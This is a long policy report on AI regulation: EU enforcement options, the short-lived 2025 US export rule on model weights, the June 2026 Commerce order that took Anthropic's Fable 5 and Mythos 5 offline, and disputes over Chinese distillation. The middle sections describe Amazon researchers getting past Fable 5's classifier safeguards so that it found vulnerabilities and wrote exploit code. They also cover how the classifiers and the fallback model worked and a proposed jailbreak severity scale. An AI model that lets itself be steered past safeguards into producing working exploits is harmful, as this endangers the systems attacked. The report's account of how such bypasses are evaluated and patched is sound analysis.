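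The politics also differed. American companies made most of the models that the strictest rules would cover, so the cost to European industry looked small. Concern about differing national laws built support for a single EU law. Nobody had a veto like Governor Newsom's. Under EU voting rules, at least four countries must oppose a law to block it, so France, Germany and Italy could not have stopped the act without a fourth country.

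Europe's wish for home-grown AI makes the Commission's power to remove models harder to use. The act's stated reasons for the open-source exemption include research and growth in the European economy. A downloaded model also protects its users against a foreign government's decisions, and this protection seemed more valuable after Europeans lost access to two Anthropic models in June 2026. If the Commission removed a leading open model, it would weaken that protection for companies that had not yet downloaded a copy. If it removed an American hosted model, European customers would suffer the kind of loss that Washington had just imposed. Good European substitutes would reduce this loss, and a restriction on American models would then help companies such as Mistral.

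The US government can also retaliate. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a different law. The Commission also depends on cooperation from American developers. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. The Commission's resources are modest, and 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

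The act also gives the Commission the easier option of negotiating with a developer, making its promises to reduce a risk legally binding and closing the case. A developer that wants to keep its European customers has good reason to agree, so the threat of removal may influence it even if the Commission never carries it out. The threat has much less influence on a developer that has already published its weights and earns nothing in Europe.

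## The short-lived US export rule on model weights, 2025

The United States briefly tried to control where model weights could go, whereas California and the European Union wrote rules about how companies test and release models. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the weights of the most advanced AI models on its export-control list. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

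### Groundwork in 2023 and 2024

In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that required developers to notify the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. Developers had to report how they protected the weights from theft and how the model performed in safety tests. The order did not restrict publication or exports, but California's SB 1047 and the export rule adopted its 10²⁶ threshold.

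The order also called for a study of open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department office, invited comments in February 2024 and received 332, according to its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*. Mozilla, the Center for Democracy & Technology and dozens of other groups and academics urged the department to protect openness.

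In July, NTIA (2024) recommended that the government watch for risks but not restrict the open-weight models then available. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time, but did not rule out future restrictions. Under what NTIA called "active monitoring", officials would collect evidence about what open models could do and how far they lagged behind closed ones, compare it with set thresholds, and act if the risks became significant enough. The Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank New America, welcomed the approach in *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024).

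Some members of Congress wanted BIS to have clearer authority over AI models. In May 2024 a bipartisan group led by Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the ENFORCE Act. The bill would have amended the 2018 export-control act to cover AI systems that threaten national security, and would have let BIS require licenses for Americans who help foreigners develop them. It would also have made open models easier to control by removing obstacles in the existing law, which protects the exchange of "informational materials". The committee approved the bill that month, but the full House never voted on it. BIS issued its 2025 rule under the unamended 2018 act and did not restrict open models.

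### What the rule controlled

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), covered both advanced chips and model weights. For weights, it added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. The entry covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and required a license to send their weights to any country.

BIS reasoned that controls on smaller models would not work, because companies already stored those models' weights around the world and foreign developers offered comparable models. It expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier. It also argued that one leak could do lasting damage, because a terrorist group that obtained a model's weights might keep the model's full capabilities permanently.

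The rule's strictness depended mainly on where the recipient had its headquarters. BIS listed 18 trusted countries and territories besides the United States, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan.

| Recipient's headquarters | Model weights | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States or a listed ally | No license if the recipient meets security requirements, except for use in arms-embargoed countries and Macau | Generally no license for use in the listed countries |
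| Most other countries, such as India, Poland and Israel | License required; BIS presumes denial | License required above a small exempt amount; BIS presumes approval up to a national quota |
| China, other arms-embargoed countries and Macau | License required; BIS presumes denial | License required for the most advanced chips; BIS presumes denial |

For countries in the middle row, the rule was therefore stricter about weights than about chips. A Polish company could expect to buy some advanced chips but not to receive a copy of a controlled American model. It could still use the model as a hosted service, because the rule placed no new restrictions on access over the internet.

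The rule also avoided the conflict over foreign staff that an export control on weights could easily cause. BIS exempted people who worked for companies based in the United States or the listed countries from the deemed-export requirement, so an American laboratory did not need a license for its Indian engineers to work with the weights.

The rule also covered some models trained abroad. If a laboratory in the United Arab Emirates had trained a closed model above the threshold on chips subject to US export law, the model's weights would have become subject to that law too. The laboratory would have needed a US license to send the model to a customer in Egypt.

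The rule did not cover open weights, in line with the existing exclusion for published technology. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks "for now". It mentioned small research groups that study safety and small companies that had built translation tools on open models. As a result, a developer that could not get a license to send its weights to one bank in India could lawfully have posted them online for anyone to download. Few companies would have done so with a model they wanted to sell, but the rule did not restrict a developer that already planned to publish.

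### How the threshold could move

BIS did not want to control a closed model if anyone could download a better one. It therefore excluded any model trained with fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open-weight model. The best open-weight model would be the one with the highest average score on widely used benchmarks.

BIS counted operations with the formula already applied to the EU threshold, six per weight for each token: two to process the token and four to adjust the weights. A hypothetical closed model shows how the control would have worked:

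1. A US company trains a model with 400 billion weights on 50 trillion tokens. This takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so the company needs a license to send the weights to a bank based in India. BIS will probably refuse.
2. Another developer publishes a better open-weight model. The government estimates that matching it with published methods would take 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations.
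3. The closed model used fewer operations than that, so entry 4E091 no longer covers it. The company can send the bank a copy without a license, unless another export restriction applies.

The same figure would have determined how much further training developers could add to an open model before a closed version came under control. The limit would have been a quarter of that figure or 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, whichever was greater. In the example, the limit would rise to 3.75 × 10²⁵ operations.

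The exclusion had a weakness because it compared models by training operations, not capabilities. A week after the rule took effect, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that rivaled leading American ones. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, an earlier open-weight model. V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the same formula its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or a thirtieth of the BIS threshold. If DeepSeek's published methods were enough to match the best open model with roughly that many operations, the exclusion would not have helped the American company in the example, whose model would have stayed under control even if DeepSeek's was better. BIS had said that it would exempt closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, but the legal text did not guarantee that.

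BIS was more careful about distillation, which companies might otherwise have used to stay below the threshold. Suppose a company trains a closed model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and uses its unpublished outputs to train a second model with 3 × 10²⁵. If those outputs account for more than a tenth of the second model's training, the company must add the two figures, along with the computing used to generate the outputs. The total exceeds 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, so the second model needs a license.

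### Opposition to the chip quotas

Most of the lobbying concerned chips. Each country in the middle group had a basic quota equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 2025 through 2027 combined. A government could double its quota by giving Washington security assurances, and data center companies could apply for separate, larger allowances. American cloud companies that used one of these allowances had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the trusted group.

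Nvidia was the best-known opponent, according to Kharon, a company that researches trade and sanctions risks. Nvidia argued that the rule would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. Oracle, which was building data centers around the world, also attacked the rule. Microsoft asked the new administration to drop the quotas but keep the security requirements for data centers. TechRound reported that chip and cloud companies had lobbied for months, warning that delays would send customers to Chinese suppliers.

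Allied governments objected to the ranking of countries. Only 10 of the EU's 27 members were on the trusted list, and the European Commission protested that the rule treated parts of a single market differently. Poland and Switzerland also complained about being left off. The complaints were mostly about access to chips, although the list also determined who could receive weights.

Objections to the weight control itself were fewer and less prominent. Kanan, an AI researcher at the University of Rochester, argued in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a comment to BIS, that more computing does not necessarily make a model more dangerous. BIS had partly anticipated this, calling computing a "reasonable proxy" for performance and promising to consider better measures, but it did not address the complaint that a capable model may be harmless. BIS (2025) recorded 67 docket comments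 on the whole rule by mid-May, about a fifth as many as NTIA had received on open weights alone.

Anthropic supported the rule, but it too wrote mainly about chips, asking for tighter limits on how many a buyer could receive without a license. The companies whose models came closest to the threshold had little reason to oppose the control on model weights, since they did not normally give their weights to foreign customers.

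### The announcement and the formal repeal

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule. In a statement quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the agency called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one. BIS also said the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Neither complaint was specifically about weights. The three guidance documents BIS issued with the announcement concerned chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*.

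Although a press release could stop enforcement, it could not remove the rule from the regulations. In Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025), Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce Department official, said of the government's position, "Either fix it or don't." She said she would still advise companies to follow the published rule.

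BIS took another year and a half to fix it. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whether BIS's announcement that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was itself a rule that BIS should have sent to Congress (Pillsbury). In May 2026 GAO concluded that it was, and confirmed that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). Tech Jacks Solutions reported that the administration had sent a draft replacement for White House review in February and withdrawn it in March.

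Entry 4E091 was therefore still in the regulations when the Commerce Department acted against two Anthropic models in June 2026. BIS formally repealed the rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also introduced new controls on remote access to chips. BIS had never enforced the rule in the 22 months it was in the regulations.

### Hawley's bill and the AI Action Plan

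DeepSeek's success prompted a much broader proposal in Congress. On January 29, 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill that would have banned exports of American AI technology to China and imports of Chinese AI technology, with no threshold based on computing power. It would also have barred Americans from carrying out AI research with Chinese universities or companies and from financing Chinese AI development.

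The bill made no exception for open weights, so the import ban might have covered an American who downloaded DeepSeek's model. Willful violations of export law carry up to 20 years in prison, and news reports applied that penalty to ordinary users. Prosecutors would probably not have charged such users, but companies and universities could not have ignored the risk. The bill attracted wide publicity but never reached a vote. It would have done little to stop DeepSeek from improving its models, since the company could still have learned from published American research.

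The administration changed direction in July 2025 with America's AI Action Plan. The plan called for exporting American AI, including models, "to all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", as quoted in Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). It argued that widely used open models could become standards in business and research around the world, so the United States should want those models to be American. It left developers to choose between an open and a closed release. It also gave NTIA, which had proposed monitoring open weights a year earlier, the task of encouraging small and medium-sized businesses to adopt them.

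The plan still supported export controls, calling for better enforcement of the chip rules and for closing gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. It also called for the government to test frontier models for national security risks. But the plan was a statement of policy, so BIS remained free to control weights if the administration changed its mind.

### Whether the weight control could have lasted alone

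The rule had a stronger legal basis than the encryption controls. Companies keep closed weights secret, so the exclusion for published technology did not apply, and a company that did not want to publish its weights would have struggled to argue that BIS was suppressing its speech. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on the gun files would also have limited challenges under ordinary administrative law.

The weight control would also have done little harm. American companies could have stored their weights in most countries if they met the security requirements, and they could have sold hosted access almost anywhere. The control would mainly have hurt customers outside the trusted countries that wanted their own copy of a frontier model, such as governments that did not want to depend on American servers. Nvidia and the cloud companies would have had much less reason to object if BIS had dropped the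 quotas and kept the weight control.

BIS would have had to rewrite the rule, however, because the weight control used the same list of trusted countries that had offended those left off it. It would also have had to revise the threshold, because training runs were growing and ordinary commercial models would eventually have passed 10²⁶ operations. If the best open models still needed as little compute to train as DeepSeek's, the exclusion would not have kept up with that growth. BIS would then have been controlling closed models worse than free ones, which would have given companies a good reason to lobby against the rule.

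*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that the exemptions, especially the one for published models, made the weight control largely symbolic. That criticism is fair if the rule aimed to keep powerful models in general from spreading, but less so if it aimed to protect the few models that companies kept secret. Although a license requirement alone does not prevent theft, the rule also set security conditions for storing those models abroad, which might have made them harder to steal.

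The weight control could probably have lasted a few years on its own, mainly because it would have blocked few transactions that companies wanted to make. The AI Action Plan made a conflict more likely because the US government was now encouraging companies to sell complete AI systems abroad, and a presumption against sending weights to India or the Gulf states would have blocked some of the sales it wanted.

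## The 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

BIS never enforced its control on model weights, and that control would not have restricted hosted access anyway. The Commerce Department went much further on June 12, 2026, when it told Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign person use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, the company's two newest models. Anthropic shut both off for everyone that night, and the department lifted the requirement 18 days later. Rozenshtein observes that the United States had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

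### The Pentagon dispute and the spread of Mythos

Anthropic was already fighting the government in court. The Pentagon had wanted a contract that let it use Claude for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk". Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the government had never applied this label to an American business. Anthropic sued in California, and its complaint, copied on the local blog Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2026), named the Treasury and State Departments as well as the Pentagon. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* describes a second suit in a Washington appeals court and a letter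 of support from dozens of researchers at OpenAI and Google. A court suspended the label, but the litigation was unfinished in June.

Relations had improved in April, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that could find unknown software flaws and combine them into working attacks. The company thought the model was too dangerous for general release. It gave access to 12 companies under Project Glasswing, a program to let defenders fix their software before attackers found the flaws, and then to about 40 more. Officials later approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarize, Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 others, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China.

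Other news reports named the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House told reporters it had threatened Anthropic with export controls over the matter. A source close to Anthropic replied that Anthropic had cut off the customer without any such threat.

### From launch to shutdown, June 9 to 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday, June 9. Mythos 5 went to a small group of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations for dangerous requests. When the classifiers blocked a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that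 someone who got slightly past them would still be unlikely to reach anything dangerous.

Officials knew the launch was coming. US and British government testers had helped examine the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company also says the government explicitly approved the release. A source close to Anthropic made a weaker claim in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that the company had notified officials several times and they had not objected.

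On June 10, Amodei published an essay calling for mandatory outside testing of frontier models. He also argued that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger that AI-assisted attacks posed to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

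Administration officials say they spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m. He wrote that, until further notice, Anthropic needed a license to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account, adds that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restriction. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access.

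### Why a rule about foreign persons became a global shutdown

Anthropic could have complied with the words "any destination worldwide" fairly easily, since a company can block most foreign internet addresses. The words "wherever located" posed a harder problem. Suppose a Chicago law firm has 200 employees using Fable 5, five of them on temporary work visas. Anthropic would have needed a license for those five but not for the other 195. It knew which firm was paying, but it had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, and the order took effect at once. Shutting the models off for everyone was the only sure way to comply.

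The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom the company presumably needed to fix the problem.

With more time, Anthropic might have found a way to keep serving Americans. It could have asked users for identity documents, a stricter version of the screening Defense Distributed uses for its gun files, or had business customers certify their staff. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It did make the order's effects visible to American customers. But nobody has shown how the company could have identified the Americans among hundreds of millions of users in an evening.

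Officials probably did not mind the result, since Christakis points out that they had first asked for a voluntary withdrawal that would have covered Americans too. He finds no other law that would have let them demand a withdrawal quickly. Emergency economic powers require the president to declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to making them stop. Export law was available immediately, but it treats people differently by nationality, so on paper the order denied the model to a Canadian defending a hospital network while leaving it available to an American criminal.

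### The two accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case on X on June 13. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* shows that he presented it as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so it is partly second-hand. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides had found a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. The administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and when Amodei refused, officials reluctantly turned to export controls. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious by definition.

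Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its June 12 statement. It said that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic doubted that any company could make a model impossible to jailbreak, and said that recalling models over narrow failures would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry.

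Both sides agree that Amazon got past a safeguard, that officials wanted the model withdrawn, and that Anthropic left it running until the letter came. Whether Anthropic "refused" depends partly on what officials had asked for. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's opening position was that it would do nothing because the issue was not real. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic's complaint that it had no warning conflicts with the officials' account that they spent the morning pleading with it, unless they did not describe the bypass as a national security threat in the earlier calls.

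The evidence on the danger favors Anthropic, although much of it comes from Anthropic. The company later tested eight models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar controls, read Amazon's report after receiving it from Anthropic and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. Christakis cites a New York Times article saying that some of the officials involved came to regard Amazon's report as misleading. Their view is the strongest evidence because they were on the government's side, but they did not speak publicly.

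Several claims remain unverified:

- **Chinese access.** Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one unnamed person who said that officials suspected a China-linked group of reaching Mythos. It was unclear which group, or how it got in. Anthropic says that officials did not raise this in their talks about the bypass.
- **Amazon's reason for testing.** According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, it is unclear whether Amazon acted on its own initiative. Politico's source said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.
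- **The other companies' calls.** Nobody has published what the five or more other companies told officials.
- **Actual harm.** Anthropic said it had received no report of a jailbreak that led to a harmful result, and the government has not published evidence of one.

### The open letter, the talks and the lifting of the order

In an open letter on Sunday, June 14, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, asked Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the order. The signatories argued that other leading models had the same weakness and that the shutdown hurt defenders more than attackers. The letter had more than 40 signatories that evening, including Moussouris and the computer scientist Paul Vixie, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Two days later it had nearly 150, and Defense One (2026) reported that they included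 representatives of Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom.

Anthropic's technical staff, by then in Washington, met Commerce officials on Monday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible for any current model. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the talks then made more progress under Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, while Amodei stepped back to reduce friction.

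On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the list at more than 100 American companies and agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, the model with the stronger safeguards, stayed offline. That would make sense if officials trusted Mythos 5's approved users more than they trusted Fable 5's safeguards.

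He lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, at the cost of interrupting more harmless programming work. Researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also made four broader commitments:

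1. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it would give officials early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign staff to help them test both.
2. It would quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
3. It would set up teams for joint research and supply a significant amount of computing power for government tests.
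4. It would work with the government and competitors on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Some of this continued work Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years. None of the commitments gives officials a formal veto over a release. Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The Amazon finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right.

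### Whether answering a query is an export

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, as BIS had with chip companies in 2022. The department usually sends such letters about dealings with particular buyers who may be involved in weapons programs, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but this was the first to apply to every foreigner in the world.

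Harvard Law Review examines the two provisions that he cited. Section 744.22 of the EAR concerns exports for military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It is an odd basis for an order that covered Canadians and Japanese and identified no military-intelligence use. The other provision, in the 2018 export-control act, allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. That looks like a better fit, but it still requires an export, and a hosted model's weights never leave the server.

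For a user in Toronto, the department would have to argue that Anthropic sends the model abroad when it sends an answer. For a foreign user in Chicago, it would have to show a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release and that potential access is not one, because neither reveals the underlying technology. Reading Fable's answers also reveals very little about how Fable works.

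The government could reply that access to a model eventually transfers its capability, because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review counters that an engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. If that possibility does not create a release, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't either.

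A narrower order would have given the government a better case. Letting foreign employees handle the weights probably counts as a release, so the department could have controlled that access. It could also have used Rozenshtein's theory that some answers are controlled technology, which might cover help with restricted hacking tools. To justify blocking every answer under that theory, the department would have had to argue that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate the dangerous answers from the rest. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework "facially plausible", but this argument depends on the disputed facts about the bypass. Lutnick's letter also named the two models rather than particular kinds of answer.

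Opponents had several other arguments, some stronger than others. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic might plausibly have relied on the published exclusion. This seems doubtful, because Fable's customers could use the model but never received software they were free to pass on.

The Berman Amendment exempts "informational materials" from sanctions law. It would probably help Anthropic if the order were based on that law, since the model's answers are mostly text. But Lutnick relied on export law, which has no such provision. The amendment mainly rules out sanctions law as an alternative that government lawyers might have tried.

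The major questions doctrine poses a larger threat to the order. Under this doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision against President Trump's emergency tariffs. A power to decide who may use any leading AI model would seem important enough to require such authorization, and the House's January vote on remote access suggests that Congress had not yet clearly granted it. The government could answer that a temporary letter about two models is far narrower in scope than a worldwide tariff, and that Congress had given it broad authority over emerging technology.

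Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because of the First Amendment. The encryption cases protected people who wanted to publish source code, so they would have been less useful to Anthropic than to a developer of open models.

### The Legion lawsuit

No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American startup that had built its litigation software on Fable 5, filed the first challenge on June 23 in a federal court in Washington. It argued that the order exceeded "every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest" and asked the judge to set it aside. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion also planned to seek an injunction. The company said losing the model was eroding its viability as a business.

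Legion might have struggled to get a ruling on the merits, because the Ninth Circuit's gun-file decision limited challenges under the same 2018 act. That decision does not bind courts in Washington, D.C., and it probably still allows a claim that an agency acted entirely outside its powers.

The controls ended a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, as saying, "This case was never just about Legion." But the company no longer had a practical reason to pay for the litigation. The Commerce Department therefore avoided a possible defeat and can try the same legal theory again.

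### Who had an interest in the order

The Pentagon dispute made many observers suspect retaliation. Officials had singled out one company, which they were already fighting in court, over an ability that a competitor's model seemed to share. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. Sacks denied any connection, and a White House official told Axios that the two disputes were unrelated. The government partly eased the order after two weeks, which is some evidence against a plan to cripple the company. It also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model in late June, and OpenAI did, which suggests that Anthropic was not the only target. Hostility probably made officials less willing to accept Anthropic's explanation, but there is no direct evidence that it caused the order.

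The NSA's role is unclear because reports conflict. The Washington Post reported that the agency was urging emergency export controls before Fable's launch, after learning how widely Anthropic had shared Mythos. The New York Times reported that the NSA was not involved in the decision itself. Both reports could be true if the agency argued for controls earlier and others made the decision on June 12. In that case, Amazon's report triggered a measure that part of the government already wanted.

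Amazon had at least $13 billion invested in Anthropic, though CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy, describes the two companies as competitors. A long shutdown would have damaged the investment, so it is hard to see the warning as simply an attack on a rival. Sources familiar with Amazon say Jassy told Bessent he was worried about every frontier model, but such sources have an obvious reason to present him favorably. Whatever the motive, Rasser objects that a company with its own commercial interests reported privately to a cabinet secretary, and that officials acted without any publicly visible independent check. He wants Congress to create a review agency instead.

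Most customers could fall back on Anthropic's other models, which stayed online. Investors worried about what might come next. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) quotes Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank, who wrote that anything more than a temporary interruption would be "not great news for U.S. tech firms". Anthropic had a strong reason to settle quickly because it had recently filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, at a valuation above $900 billion.

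Allied governments got no warning. In France, politicians on both the right and the left were alarmed. Bruno Retailleau, a conservative presidential candidate, said that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight", and the left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of a digital colony. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said the episode showed the need for technological sovereignty and that such measures should not discriminate against partners. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, noted that hospitals and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5.

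Washington's own policy made the allies' complaint harder to dismiss. A week before the order, President Trump had signed a memorandum meant to stop companies from disabling AI systems that American forces depend on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the government then made Anthropic do this to US allies. The June 26 easing favored American organizations, and on June 30 Anthropic was still negotiating access for foreign members of Glasswing.

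The day after the shutdown, Anthropic's competitor Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and marketed it as available across borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this a response to the order. The order could have prompted only the marketing and perhaps the release date, because training such a model takes much longer than a day.

### Why the order worked quickly and ended early

Anthropic shut the models down less than five hours after Lutnick's letter. Lutnick did not have to publish a rule, hold a hearing or persuade a judge, and Anthropic could turn the models off centrally because it hosted them. The legal argument was weak, but a company facing criminal penalties will usually comply before it challenges an order. Anthropic then chose to negotiate, and a customer filed the first lawsuit.

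The reason the order ended so soon is less clear. Officials had told Anthropic that they would lift it once the company met their security concerns, and they could argue that the new classifier did so. The order may therefore have ended because that condition was met. But the government had reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, and it accepted one that addressed a single technique. It also had other reasons to end the order quickly. It was trying to sell American AI to allies through an export program while denying them the best American model, and a request for an injunction was on the way. Anthropic's tests also suggested that Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same vulnerabilities, and Lutnick could not order that model offline.

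Given these pressures, it is doubtful that the government could have kept Fable 5 offline for many months on the same evidence. Officials may not have had to give in, though, and nobody outside the talks knows which pressure mattered most. The order was more useful as a bargaining tool. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. After the shutdown, an administration official told Axios that any future model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government before release.

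## The dispute over Chinese open-weight models in the United States

On July 22, 2026, three weeks after Anthropic restored Fable 5, a White House official accused Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, of copying it. Moonshot was preparing to release a new open-weight model, Kimi K3. The Commerce Department had been able to stop Fable 5 with one letter because Anthropic is an American company that hosts its own models, but it could not stop Moonshot the same way. Export controls also apply to what leaves a country, and K3 was entering the United States. Most of the possible restrictions would therefore have applied to Americans who wanted to use the model. By early December the government had considered several of these restrictions and adopted few.

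### Kimi K3 and the accusation of copying

Kimi K3 worried officials because it performed close to the best American models, cost less to use and would be free to download. The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026) gave July 27 as its expected public release date. Customers liked the model for the same reasons, but it threatened American companies that sell access to closed models. According to The Edge Singapore, nearly free Chinese models undercut the revenue these companies need to recover their spending on data centers and staff.

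Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had built a special platform to distill American models on a large scale. Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that he named Fable 5 as a target. In *White House*, Stan (2026) described a further accusation that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Moonshot denied copying Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same month that the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies if it found they had stolen intellectual property through distillation.

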